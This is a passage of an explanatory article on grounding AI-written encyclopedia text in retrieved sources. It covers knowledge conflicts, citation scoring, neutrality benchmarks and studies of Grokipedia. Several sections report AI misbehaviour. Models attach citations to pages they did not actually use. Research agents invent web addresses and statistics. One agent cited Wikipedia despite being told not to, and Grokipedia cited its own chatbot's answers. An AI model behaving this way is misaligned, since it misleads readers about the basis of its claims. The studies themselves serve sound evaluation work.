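Jeripity Venkata then asked five newer models 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works such as films, and paired each question with a sentence asserting a different answer. The table shows how often the models adopted that answer. The last column covers 100 of the questions.

| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
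|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

All five models complied every time they were told to use only the document. Most relied on memory more often after giving an answer of their own, especially if the subject was well known. After answering first, Claude followed the sentence for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects but only 71.7% of the most popular ones. This is a reason to supply the sources before the first draft rather than correct a draft the model wrote from memory.

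The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without help, so the sentence often contradicted a guess. Sun, Bai and Dredze (*Task Matters*, 2025) kept only answers that a model gave consistently however they worded the question. They then varied the task and supplied passages that agreed with the answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly.

When a passage contradicted what a model knew, the model could still copy a sentence from it almost as well, but accuracy fell on tasks that required knowledge, whether the model had to use the passage or ignore it. When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that matched its knowledge. When it had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with a matching passage to 71.8% with an absurd contradiction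 and 33.7% with a plausible one.

In one of the tasks, which resembles neutral writing, the model received two contradictory passages and had to recognize that both answers were possible. When the contradictions were plausible, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100, and the best of the six models scored only 60.9. The models chose from four options instead of writing, so their scores are an imperfect guide to how they would describe a dispute in prose.

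Sun, Bai and Dredze also found that repeating a passage made models rely on it more, and that in many of the remaining errors, models chose the answer that appeared most often. In the drinking-age paragraph, several news stories about one traffic study could give that study more influence than it deserves.

### Why a fixed rule fails

It might seem simplest to tell the model always to trust the page, or always to trust its memory. Pham and Tran show why either rule fails in some settings. They score a method by the percentage of answers it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with zero for declining to answer. If a share f of the pages is right, then any fixed rule has

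score = f × (score on right pages) + (1 − f) × (score on wrong pages)

which is a straight line. With the model Qwen3.5-35B, methods that follow the page scored between 64 and 72 on right pages and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. Astute RAG, a method that starts from the model's memory, scored 40 and −8. Take a page-following method that scores 70 and −65. If 90% of pages are right, it scores 56.5 overall and Astute RAG scores 35.2. If half are right, it scores 2.5 and Astute RAG scores 16. The lines cross when about two thirds of the pages are right.

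For each question, a method called AdaCAD gives the page more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. But the size of the change doesn't show whether the page or the model is wrong. When the page was wrong, AdaCAD gave it an average weight of 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it wasn't. On 267 questions that Llama 3.1 could answer unaided, a wrong page led to a wrong answer 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD and 19.9% of the time with an ordinary prompt.

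Pham and Tran argue that a good decision needs two things, an estimate of how often the pages are right in a particular setting and separate evidence about the page and the model. In log-odds form,

log-odds that the page is right rather than the model = prior log-odds + evidence

This resembles the earlier illustration, except that the prior here is a measurable rate, while b is a habit of the model. The system has the model write down what it knows as separate notes, keeps both answers, and lets the user set the share of pages expected to be right. It scored 45.3 with Qwen, against 29.4 for the best existing method. It did not help where the model knew little, and on questions about housing law it scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt.

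Wikipedia's verifiability policy rules out using a model's memory as a source, because readers can't check it. If a model remembers a different number of road deaths from the one in the retrieved passage, it can't put the remembered number in the article. The conflict is still a sign that the passage may be wrong, and an editor can look for another source.

The finished text may not reveal a conflict between a source and what the model learned in training. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, give the example of a page claiming that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that answers "no" may have noticed the error or may have ignored the page altogether. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 questions with deliberately altered passages. Accuracy was 63.0% with ordinary RAG, 73.5% when the model was told to override passages that conflicted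 with established facts, and 78.1% when it stated the passage's answer and its own before deciding. An editor could use the last method to check sources, preferably separately from drafting, since models are less likely to change an answer they have already given.

### From facts to framing

All these experiments on conflict concern facts, where a retrieved passage can contradict what the model learned in training. But two framings of the drinking-age dispute can both be consistent with every passage, so the passages give the model no reason to depart from the framing it would use by default. This is the case in the earlier illustration where e is close to zero. A model that follows the passage on 99% of factual questions could still lean strongly toward one side in how it arranges and words those facts.

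If models hold on to well-known facts more firmly than obscure ones, they may also hold on to stock phrases about a much-debated law. The experiments did not test this.

The effect of instructions probably carries over less well, because "be neutral" doesn't specify which argument to put last, whereas "use only this document" does specify where to find the answer. An editor can narrow this gap by turning some framing choices into statements or instructions. For example, the editor can note that "most studies find fewer road deaths, and two find no effect", or require a particular order for the arguments, which the model can then follow or contradict. The editor then decides the framing, but at least the decision is in writing and other editors can challenge it.

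### Evidence that retrieval reduces bias

Grounding can also weaken a learned lean. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, tested more than 13 types of social bias, including bias about race, religion and disability. In their main test, Llama-3-8B filled a blank in a sentence with one of two words, only one of which fitted a stereotype. Julius, for example, had experience with rescuing either "men" or "women" in distress. The bias score for each sentence is

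max(0, log P(stereotype word) − log P(other word))

The difference inside the parentheses is the log-odds of the stereotype, so it closely matches the left side of the earlier illustration. The researchers measured it with no documents and with five retrieved passages of about 250 words, from either Wikipedia articles or a broad sample of the web. They repeated the test with an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

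| Documents | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia | 2.33 | 3.41 |
| Web sample | 2.31 | 3.53 |

If the logarithms are natural, 2.72 corresponds to odds of about 15 to 1 for the stereotype, 2.33 to about 10 to 1, and 3.41 to about 30 to 1. For direct answers, retrieval reduced bias in nine of the ten categories in this test, all except socioeconomic status. It also reduced overall bias in two other tests, where the model wrote its own text.

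Zhang and colleagues found that retrieving stereotypes increased bias. This is compatible with Parihar and Cheng's result, because they retrieved ordinary passages on many subjects. Parihar and Cheng suggest that the variety of these passages disrupts stereotyped predictions. If so, the earlier illustration is too simple, because it treats b as fixed when retrieved documents may shrink it.

The formula counts any preference for the other word as zero, so preferences in opposite directions do not cancel out. A model with log-odds of +3 on half the sentences and −3 on the rest would score 1.5, despite having no overall lean. Documents that merely made the model less sure of its choices would lower that score too, so this is another possible explanation.

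Step-by-step reasoning raised the score considerably when the model had documents, but made little difference without them. Parihar and Cheng suggest that when a model has to justify its answer, it may fall back on stereotyped assumptions. This matters for RAG because many current systems reason at length before they write. But both models in the study were small, and the second, Mistral-7B, gave less consistent results. In the fill-in-the-blank test, retrieval made Mistral more biased in some categories, including disability and nationality.

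## Writing from the sources and checking each citation

A model can write the drinking-age paragraph in a single pass, but an editor who finds a lean in the result can't easily tell which choice produced it. Splitting the work into steps leaves a record to inspect. A person, a model or a mixture of the two could follow this procedure:

1. Read the passages one at a time and list the claims in each, with the exact words that each claim rests on.
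2. Group the claims by viewpoint, with a separate group for facts that nobody disputes, and mark the ones the paragraph has to include.
3. Decide whether each claim is a fact, a disputed finding or an opinion that needs attribution.
4. Write the paragraph from the list, adding nothing that isn't on it.
5. Put a citation directly after each claim.
6. Reread each cited passage next to the finished claim, then go back through the list for anything the draft has lost.

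The first three steps might give this list for five invented passages.

| Passage | Claim | Viewpoint | How to write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, research review | The limit reduces road deaths among young people | For the limit | As a finding |
| A, research review | Studies disagree about binge drinking | Neither | Report the disagreement |
| B, government page | The drinking age is 21 | Undisputed | State plainly |
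| C, essay by a critic | Students ignore the law | Against | Attribute to critics |
| C, essay by a critic | Student drinking has moved out of sight | Against | Attribute to critics |
| D, campaign report | People who can vote and enlist at 18 should be able to buy alcohol | Against | Attribute to campaigners |
| E, road-safety agency | The limit reduces road deaths among young people | For the limit | As a finding |

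### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduces two scores for checking a draft against its sources. Both use a natural language inference model, which tests whether one text implies another. The function φ(P, s) equals 1 if the passages P, joined into one text, imply the sentence s, and 0 if they don't.

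Citation recall is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and for which φ(all cited passages, s) = 1. Citation precision is the share of citations that count as correct. No citation counts as correct if the sentence fails the recall test. If the sentence passes, a citation c is still wrong when it is surplus, which means that

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other cited passages, s) = 1

In other words, the passage can't support the sentence alone, and the other passages support it just as well without this one. Here are both scores for a four-sentence version of the drinking-age paragraph.

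| Sentence | Cites | Supported? | Correct citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The drinking age in the United States is 21. | B | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. The limit reduces road deaths among young people, but studies disagree about its effect on binge drinking. | A, E | Yes, by A alone | 1 of 2 |
| 3. Opponents argue that people who can vote and enlist at 18 should be able to buy alcohol, and that students ignore the law anyway. | C, D | Yes, by C and D together | 2 of 2 |
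| 4. Student drinking has moved out of sight, and alcohol poisoning has become more common. | C | No, C doesn't mention poisoning | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 3/4, or 75%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. Citation support, the share of cited sentences whose sources support them, is also 75% because every sentence has a citation.

The penalty for citing E is harsh, because E supports the first half of sentence 2. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes the same fault in sentence-level scoring and instead tests each claim separately, which would make E a correct citation. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) also describes the original definition as penalizing extra citations too heavily. Putting each citation directly after its claim, as in step 5, makes it easier for people to check claims separately too.

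### Citing while writing or afterwards

A system can add citations as it writes or look for sources after finishing the text. Gao and colleagues tested both methods with an early version of ChatGPT on factual questions. When the model wrote from five passages and cited them as it went, citation recall was 73.6%. When it answered from memory and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, recall was only 26.7%, although the answers contained nearly as many correct facts.

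The passage that a search ranks highest is often on the same subject as the sentence but doesn't support it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that treatment X reduces symptom Y. A vector search returns papers that mention both, whether they confirm the effect, refute it or study something else.

Later results are more favourable to adding citations after the text is written. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared four methods of each type, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. Human checkers found every claim properly backed in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, and in 69% of those with citations written alongside the text. On a fact-verification task, citing while writing scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%) but supplied far fewer of the expected citations (27%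 against 74%). The methods differed in more than timing. One of those that cited afterwards also searched again and verified each citation, which may explain part of its advantage. Results for citing afterwards also depend on the technique used. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) reports a sentence-level F1 of 47.4 for a structured method and 7.8 for simply prompting a model to add the citations.

None of these scores measures whether the model used the page it cites. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the page also influenced what the model wrote. A model might write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a page that supports the statement, which they call post-rationalization. Citations that software adds to a finished text are unfaithful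 by design, but a model that cites while it writes can also post-rationalize.

To test for it, they copied a few words from a model's cited statement into another document and asked the question again. When the altered document was relevant but previously uncited, the model cited it in 57% of the answers that repeated the words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model, stricter counting and a control run without the planted words. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

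The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. These rates are far below 57%, though the models and counting methods differed. Three versions of the model trained to search and answer correctly did no better. The test shows that a model can choose citations by matching words, but it doesn't show that the model wrote the answer from memory.

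In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for memory more directly by changing a value, usually a year, everywhere it appeared in the passages and asking again. If the model still gave the original value, it must have answered from memory. Across six open models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify. The four largest models put a citation on 89% to 100% of these remembered claims, about as often as on claims from the passages. The rates depend on the size of the change. For one model, the rate was 8.2% when the years moved by 18 to 40, but 4.6% when they moved by two to five.

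In a test by Abbas and colleagues, an automatic support checker did no better than chance at picking out claims that a model had made from memory. It missed plain contradictions. For one model, none of the 35 remembered claims matched the value in the cited passage, yet the checker gave them a higher average support score (0.329) than claims taken from the passages (0.214). Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, but in their test the passages no longer agreed. Three other checkers of the same type also failed. A person comparing two dates would probably notice the mismatch, and a larger language model might too.

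A correct but unfaithful citation still satisfies Wikipedia's verifiability policy, because the source supports the sentence, but it can give a minority finding undue weight. Suppose again that 18 of 20 studies find that the age limit reduces road deaths, and the model writes from memory that the limit has little effect. A search for a source to support that sentence could well find one of the other two studies, and nobody would have looked at the 18 studies that found a reduction. Starting from a list of claims avoids this, because the sources determine what the draft can contain before the model starts writing.

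### An early test with arguments for and against

In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could write up a dispute from supplied arguments without adding or omitting any. The arguments came from ProCon, a Britannica website that lists points for and against on 72 debated topics. The researchers, mostly at Google, adapted a 64-billion-parameter chatbot model using 80 sample responses. For each question, the model received one to three arguments per side and had to write an introductory sentence, then present both sides.

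They defined a hallucination as a response containing at least one argument that the model had not received, and a coverage error as one that completely dropped a supplied argument. At the more random of two settings, 20% of responses contained errors. They also found subtler faults:

- A small change of meaning, such as "consensus" becoming "unanimity".
- The loss of part of an argument.
- The same argument appearing twice.
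- Swapped perspectives, with arguments for presented as arguments against.

They then compared three detectors. The first counted words shared between the response and the arguments. The second, called salience, used the model's gradients to estimate how strongly each input word influenced each output word. The third was another language model, trained as a classifier on artificial errors. These errors were easy to make by editing the inputs of sound responses. Deleting an argument that the response uses turns the response into a hallucination, and adding an argument that it doesn't use creates a coverage error.

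The table gives each detector's ROC AUC, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen faulty response as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Fault | Word overlap | Salience | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added argument | 0.840 | 0.808 | 0.953 |
| Dropped argument | 0.795 | 0.852 | 0.905 |
| Subtler faults, hallucination score | 0.814 | 0.772 | 0.851 |
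| Subtler faults, coverage score | 0.834 | 0.755 | 0.756 |

The classifier was best at finding whole arguments that the response had added or dropped. Its coverage score did worse than word counting on the subtler faults. The classifier had been trained only on whole-argument errors, which probably explains much of the drop. The researchers grouped the subtler faults together, so the figures don't show how many swapped perspectives each detector caught. Word counting has no obvious way to catch a swap that leaves the words unchanged.

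The models are old, and the task was in one respect easier than writing for Wikipedia, because ProCon's editors had already extracted the arguments and sorted them into two sides. It also differed in that each side got the same number of arguments and every argument had to appear. In the drinking-age paragraph, a dropped argument is a fault only if the policy requires it, which is why the required claims are marked in step 2. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't settle when to write "many experts" and when to write "a few experts".

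### Where research systems lose their citations

Many current systems divide the work among several agents. One searches and condenses pages, another writes notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced faulty sentences in the reports of three such systems back to the agent that introduced the fault. They sorted the faults into four types:

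- Hallucination: nothing in the agent's input supports the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the sentence depends on input that had no citation.
- Uncited output: the input had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- Insufficient citations: the agent cited some of the sources it used and left out others.

In an example of the last type, an agent cited a PwC press release for a $1 billion investment in AI, and added that this was about 0.5% of annual fee income. The percentage came from other documents, which the agent didn't cite.

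Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the faults began with the orchestrator, and about 70% of the orchestrator's faults were citation mistakes rather than hallucinations. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, and its faults were mostly hallucinations, often precise invented statistics attached to real sources.

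Agents that condensed one document at a time made few mistakes. AI-Q's extracts from single pages were faulty 3.8% of the time. When it summarized all the pages from a search together, 62.0% of the sampled sentences were faulty, and the rate for its researchers' notes was 70.8%. The agents ran on different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is still a good reason to extract claims from one passage at a time.

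Two simple changes to AI-Q helped. Giving the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the notes raised recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, on a larger set of questions. Telling it not to use information without a citation raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The gains in recall are not much larger than the standard errors of three to four points. The checker, also a language model, matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

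More searching may make citations less accurate. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found that commercial models' links worked at least 94% of the time, but only 39% to 77% of cited claims passed a fact check against the page. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The scoring applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, so some failures may be sentences that the citation was not meant to support. The decline is still a reason not to collect far more material than a 150-word paragraph can use.

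### References that do not exist

Some citations can't be checked because the cited page does not open. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited. Between 5% and 18% did not open. Between 3% and 13% of all the addresses did not open and also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The researchers conclude that these addresses probably never existed, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed.

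Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent cited about 113 web addresses per question, of which 13.3% seemed invented, the highest rate. OpenAI's agent cited about 41, of which 3.5% seemed invented. For four OpenAI search models, none of the dead addresses had an archived copy, which suggests the models generated them instead of copying them from search results. All these systems date from 2025 or earlier.

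Giving three newer models a tool to test web addresses before answering cut their failure rates to below 1%. GPT-5.1 went from 16.0% to 0.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 4.9% to 0.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 6.1% to 0.1%. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because of paywalls or blocking. In a sample of these, 11% were dead, so the true failure rates are probably one or two points higher. The smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its addresses still failed.

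A system with a fixed set of passages can prevent the model from inventing references. The model writes only a passage's label, such as A or B, and ordinary software replaces it with the stored reference and rejects any label that isn't in the set. The model can still choose the wrong passage.

### Supported sentences that break the policy

Sentence 4 of the four-sentence paragraph failed because C doesn't mention alcohol poisoning. If the writer adds a sixth passage, F, with hospital figures showing that alcohol poisoning among students has become more common, C and F together support both halves of the sentence. Neither does so alone, so both citations count as correct. If the writer also removes the surplus citation to E, recall and precision both reach 100%.

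The paragraph still breaks Wikipedia's policy against original research. "Student drinking has moved out of sight, and alcohol poisoning has become more common" suggests that the first change caused the second, a claim that appears in neither C nor F. Gao and colleagues' recall score can't detect this problem, because the program joins the cited passages before testing them. Hirsch and colleagues' checker also allows a sentence to draw on several documents at once.

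When a sentence combines passages, it is better to treat any connection it draws between them as a separate claim. Sentence 4 then contains three claims: that drinking has moved out of sight (C), that poisoning has increased (F), and that the first led to the second, which has no source. The writer could separate the two facts or find a source that links them. Requiring one passage to support each whole sentence would be too strict, because it would also reject sentence 3, which combines two passages but only lists two arguments that opponents make. A program that splits sentences into claims may miss a link that is only implied, so a person should look at any sentence that cites more than one passage.

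Sentence 4 also states an opinion as fact. C is an essay in which a critic writes, in their own voice, that student drinking has moved out of sight. The passage supports the sentence, so the sentence should pass a support check. But the list of claims marks this one for attribution to critics, and the draft leaves the attribution out. An editor has to compare the sentence with that entry to catch the error, because comparing it with the passage alone would show no problem.

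Finally, a draft can score well by leaving a view out. Deleting sentences 3 and 4 from the original draft would raise recall from 75% to 100%, but it would also remove the opponents' view. This could happen by accident in a system that writes several drafts and keeps the one with the best citations. When Gao and colleagues did this with four drafts per question, recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8% with almost no change in the number of correct facts. But their questions were factual, and when the topic is a dispute, such a system might favor drafts that avoid the claims that are hardest to source. The second half of step 6 guards against this because the claims from C and D would still be on the list, marked as required, with no sentence to match them.

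## Judging a whole article for neutrality and support

A draft with perfect citations can still omit a major view, so a finished article needs separate measures of citation support, coverage and neutrality. Coverage is the share of the required claims and views that appear in the text. Neutrality concerns how the text words, attributes and weighs what it includes. Leaving out a major view hurts both coverage and neutrality, but a draft can also do well on coverage and badly on neutrality. For example, it could include every required claim, with a sound source for each, and still write that researchers "have shown" that a speed limit saves lives while critics "complain" about it.

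A single combined grade hides differences between support, coverage and neutrality. A draft that scores 100, 40 and 100 on these measures averages 80, the same as a draft that scores 80 on all three, but an editor would repair the two drafts differently.

### Competing with a human article

*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether research agents, which search the web in many steps and write a long report, can match Wikipedia's Good Articles. Good Articles have passed a review for prose, sourcing, breadth and neutrality. The researchers wanted recent articles because models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Of the articles created between March and December 2025, 304 had become Good Articles. The researchers chose 100 of these, favoring those with many references and a detailed structure.

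Each agent wrote articles on the same 100 subjects and was told not to use Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text. It compared each generated article with the Wikipedia one on 39 criteria (21 on writing, ten on neutrality and eight on breadth) and had to pick a winner on each. An agent's neutrality score is therefore the percentage of 1,000 comparisons (100 articles on ten criteria each) that its articles won.

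Two further measures concerned facts. For coverage, a smaller model listed the facts in the Wikipedia article and looked for each one in the generated article. For support, it compared each cited statement with the cited page. The table shows seven of the 11 systems.

| System | Neutrality comparisons won | Wikipedia facts covered | Cited statements supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 54.2% | 21.0% | 67.6% |
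| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 46.1% | 28.8% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-Max Deep Research | 27.7% | 22.2% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 26.1% | 30.8% | 41.7% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 24.9% | 25.1% | 57.4% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 20.4% | 29.2% | 28.3% |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 19.4% | 7.1% | 7.3% |

The systems rank differently on the three measures. Perplexity covered more facts than LangChain with GPT-5 but won fewer than half as many neutrality comparisons. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in LangChain, an open-source framework, raised its neutrality score by 35 points.

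No system covered more than 31% of Wikipedia's facts, but this is weak evidence that the articles left out important views, because an article can omit many facts and still describe every side of a dispute. On parasitic ants, for example, the agents found the general definitions but missed details such as gene counts.

Checking whether citations support a text also misses errors in the cited pages. Only 2.9% of statements from LangChain with GPT-4.1 contradicted the pages it cited, the lowest rate of any system, but 24.7% contradicted Wikipedia, the highest. Wang and colleagues suggest that it was repeating incorrect information from the pages it had found.

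### What a win rate means

A neutrality score of 54.2% means that the judge preferred the agent's article to the human one slightly more often than not. It doesn't measure how much of the text was neutral, because both articles in a comparison could have been neutral or both biased.

The ban on ties makes the score harder to read. One of the ten neutrality criteria discourages titles that combine alternative names, such as "Derry/Londonderry", which is irrelevant to most subjects, yet the judge still had to pick a winner. Suppose that a share *t* of the comparisons are really ties, which the judge settles at random, and that the agent wins a share *w* of the rest. Then

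measured win rate = (1 − t)w + t/2

If 40% of the comparisons were ties, each counted as half a win, LangChain's score of 54.2% would mean it won 57% of the rest, and Gemini 3 Pro's 46.1% would mean it won 43.5%. A judge that instead broke ties by length or style could raise or lower these scores.

It is also unclear whether LangChain really beat the human articles. If the 1,000 comparisons were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about three percentage points. But the judge decided all ten neutrality criteria for an article in a single response, so its verdicts on each article were probably correlated. If all ten always agreed, there would effectively be only 100 comparisons, and the margin would be about ten points. The true margin is somewhere in between.

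The judge could not check due weight, which depends on how prominent each view is in the literature, because its input contained only the two articles and the criteria. It had to rely on what it had learned in training or treat the human article as the standard.

Some agents also used Wikipedia despite the ban. Gemini 3 Pro cited the Wikipedia article it was being compared with in 23.4% of its statements, versus 0.1% for LangChain with GPT-5. The researchers discarded these statements when they measured coverage, but reading a Good Article may still have raised Gemini's writing scores. The agents wrote all the articles in December 2025, so current systems may do considerably better.

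### One-sided answers to debate questions

Few disputed subjects have a recent, well-reviewed human article to compare with. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, used a test that doesn't need one. They took 168 debate questions from ProCon and had GPT-5 label each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. They also measured the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported, using the debate questions and 135 more from specialists in various fields. These are the results for five research agents in August 2025:

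| Agent | One-sided answers | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 12.5% |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 53.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% |

The one-sidedness test is lenient in that an answer with nine statements for and one against passes. It is also harsh, because many of the questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", are worded to get only one side. An agent that lists reasons is doing what the user asked, although an encyclopedia writer would have to question the premise. GPT-5's agent gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, which suggests that the wording influenced it more than any fixed opinion did.

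The figures for unsupported statements need more caution. Perplexity's reports averaged about seven relevant statements. If 97.5% of these were unsupported, most reports contained no supported relevant statement. Yet the reports also averaged about six citations, 58% of them accurate. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that GPT-5 judged irrelevant, which seems odd. The researchers also excluded the roughly 15% of pages that their software couldn't open, so a statement that relied on a paywalled article would count as unsupported.

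GPT-5's verdicts on support had a correlation of 0.62 with human verdicts on 100 checks, which would mean about 81% agreement if supported and unsupported statements were equally common. GPT-5 was also judging reports by its own research agent, which got the best score on both measures. That agent may have been the best, but a judge from another company would have made the result more convincing. These figures are now most useful as a baseline for newer systems.

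### Grokipedia's sources

Grokipedia is the largest available case of an encyclopedia written by a model. xAI launched it on October 27, 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Within three days, Triedman and Mantzarlis had collected 99.8% of them and matched them with their Wikipedia counterparts for the paper *What did Elon change?* (2025). They rated the articles' sources using Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources.

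| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Grokipedia had about twice as many citations overall, which alone makes its articles more likely to contain a bad one. But doubling Wikipedia's citations would raise its share of articles with a bad citation only from 0.6% to about 1.2%, so most of the gap between the two sites must come from their choice of sources. On 2,056 controversial topics, 21.7% of Grokipedia's articles cited a blacklisted source.

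Wikipedia has an advantage in this comparison because its editors wrote the list. Triedman also works part-time for a branch of Wikimedia, though the study was independent of it. However, the results were similar with reliability scores from outside Wikipedia, with 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's going to highly rated sites. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sites the two encyclopedias cite.

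*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that Grokipedia has more citations. Across 17,790 pairs of articles, Grokipedia had 20.8 references per 1,000 words and Wikipedia had 35.0. Grokipedia's articles were longer but still had fewer references each, roughly 160 compared with Wikipedia's 220. This is probably because the sample came from Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited articles, which have far more references than typical ones and so left less room for Grokipedia to add to them.

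Some of Grokipedia's citations would pass a support check and still be worthless. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to conversations with the Grok chatbot. One supported a sentence about the scandals Guy Verhofstadt faced as Belgium's prime minister. Grokipedia was citing its own model's answer to a user who had asked it to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt.

In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, the researcher Renée DiResta recounts how a Grokipedia article falsely stated that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The article had a source for this, but the source was wrong. A support score therefore needs a separate check on source reliability, such as the ratings attached to each passage before drafting.

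Journalists who examined articles by hand also found errors. Tuquero (2025), for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that Grokipedia had often copied almost entire articles from Wikipedia, and that the sourcing was poor where the two differed. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, credits Grokipedia with finding obscure details that Wikipedia's editors could learn from.

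### Grokipedia's political framing

Yasseri and Mohammadi also compared the political leanings of the sources. Three later studies looked at the text itself: *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026), then a study by Vlahos and colleagues (July 2026), and then *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, November 2026).

| Study | Sample | Measure of slant |
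|---|---|---|
| Yasseri and Mohammadi | 17,790 pairs of much-edited articles | Average political lean of the outlets cited |
| Hadad and colleagues | 395 pairs of introductions on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories | Language of praise and conflict |
| Vlahos and colleagues | 1,394 pairs of articles on government members worldwide | Ratings by four LLM judges |
| Koch and Posztos | 1,614 pairs of biographies of US politicians | A classifier's score for each sentence |

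All four studies found some political difference between Grokipedia and Wikipedia, but the differences varied. Yasseri and Mohammadi found a shift toward right-leaning outlets, mainly in articles on politics, history and religion that Grokipedia had changed heavily. They rated each outlet without considering how the article used it, so citing a right-leaning outlet to criticize it counted the same as relying on it. Hadad and colleagues found that the two encyclopedias described largely the same people and relationships, with shifts in praise and conflict on only some topics.

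In the study by Vlahos and colleagues, the judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased, averaged over the four models. Most of the bias favored the politician. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favorable to those from parties that support gay rights, when other positions were equal. Wikipedia's were slightly more favorable to politicians from parties that support gay rights. A politician's ideology explained 22% of the variation in the ratings for Grokipedia but only 6% for Wikipedia.

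Koch and Posztos measured the political lean of biographies with a classifier that estimated, for each sentence, the probability that its author supported conservatives and the probability that its author supported liberals. A biography's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. In their February 2026 sample, 89% of Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democratic ones, and the average lean of Democratic biographies was nearly the same on both sites.

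The researchers then used each politician's voting record in Congress to place them on a scale that runs roughly from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). In November, the shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia followed this line:

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

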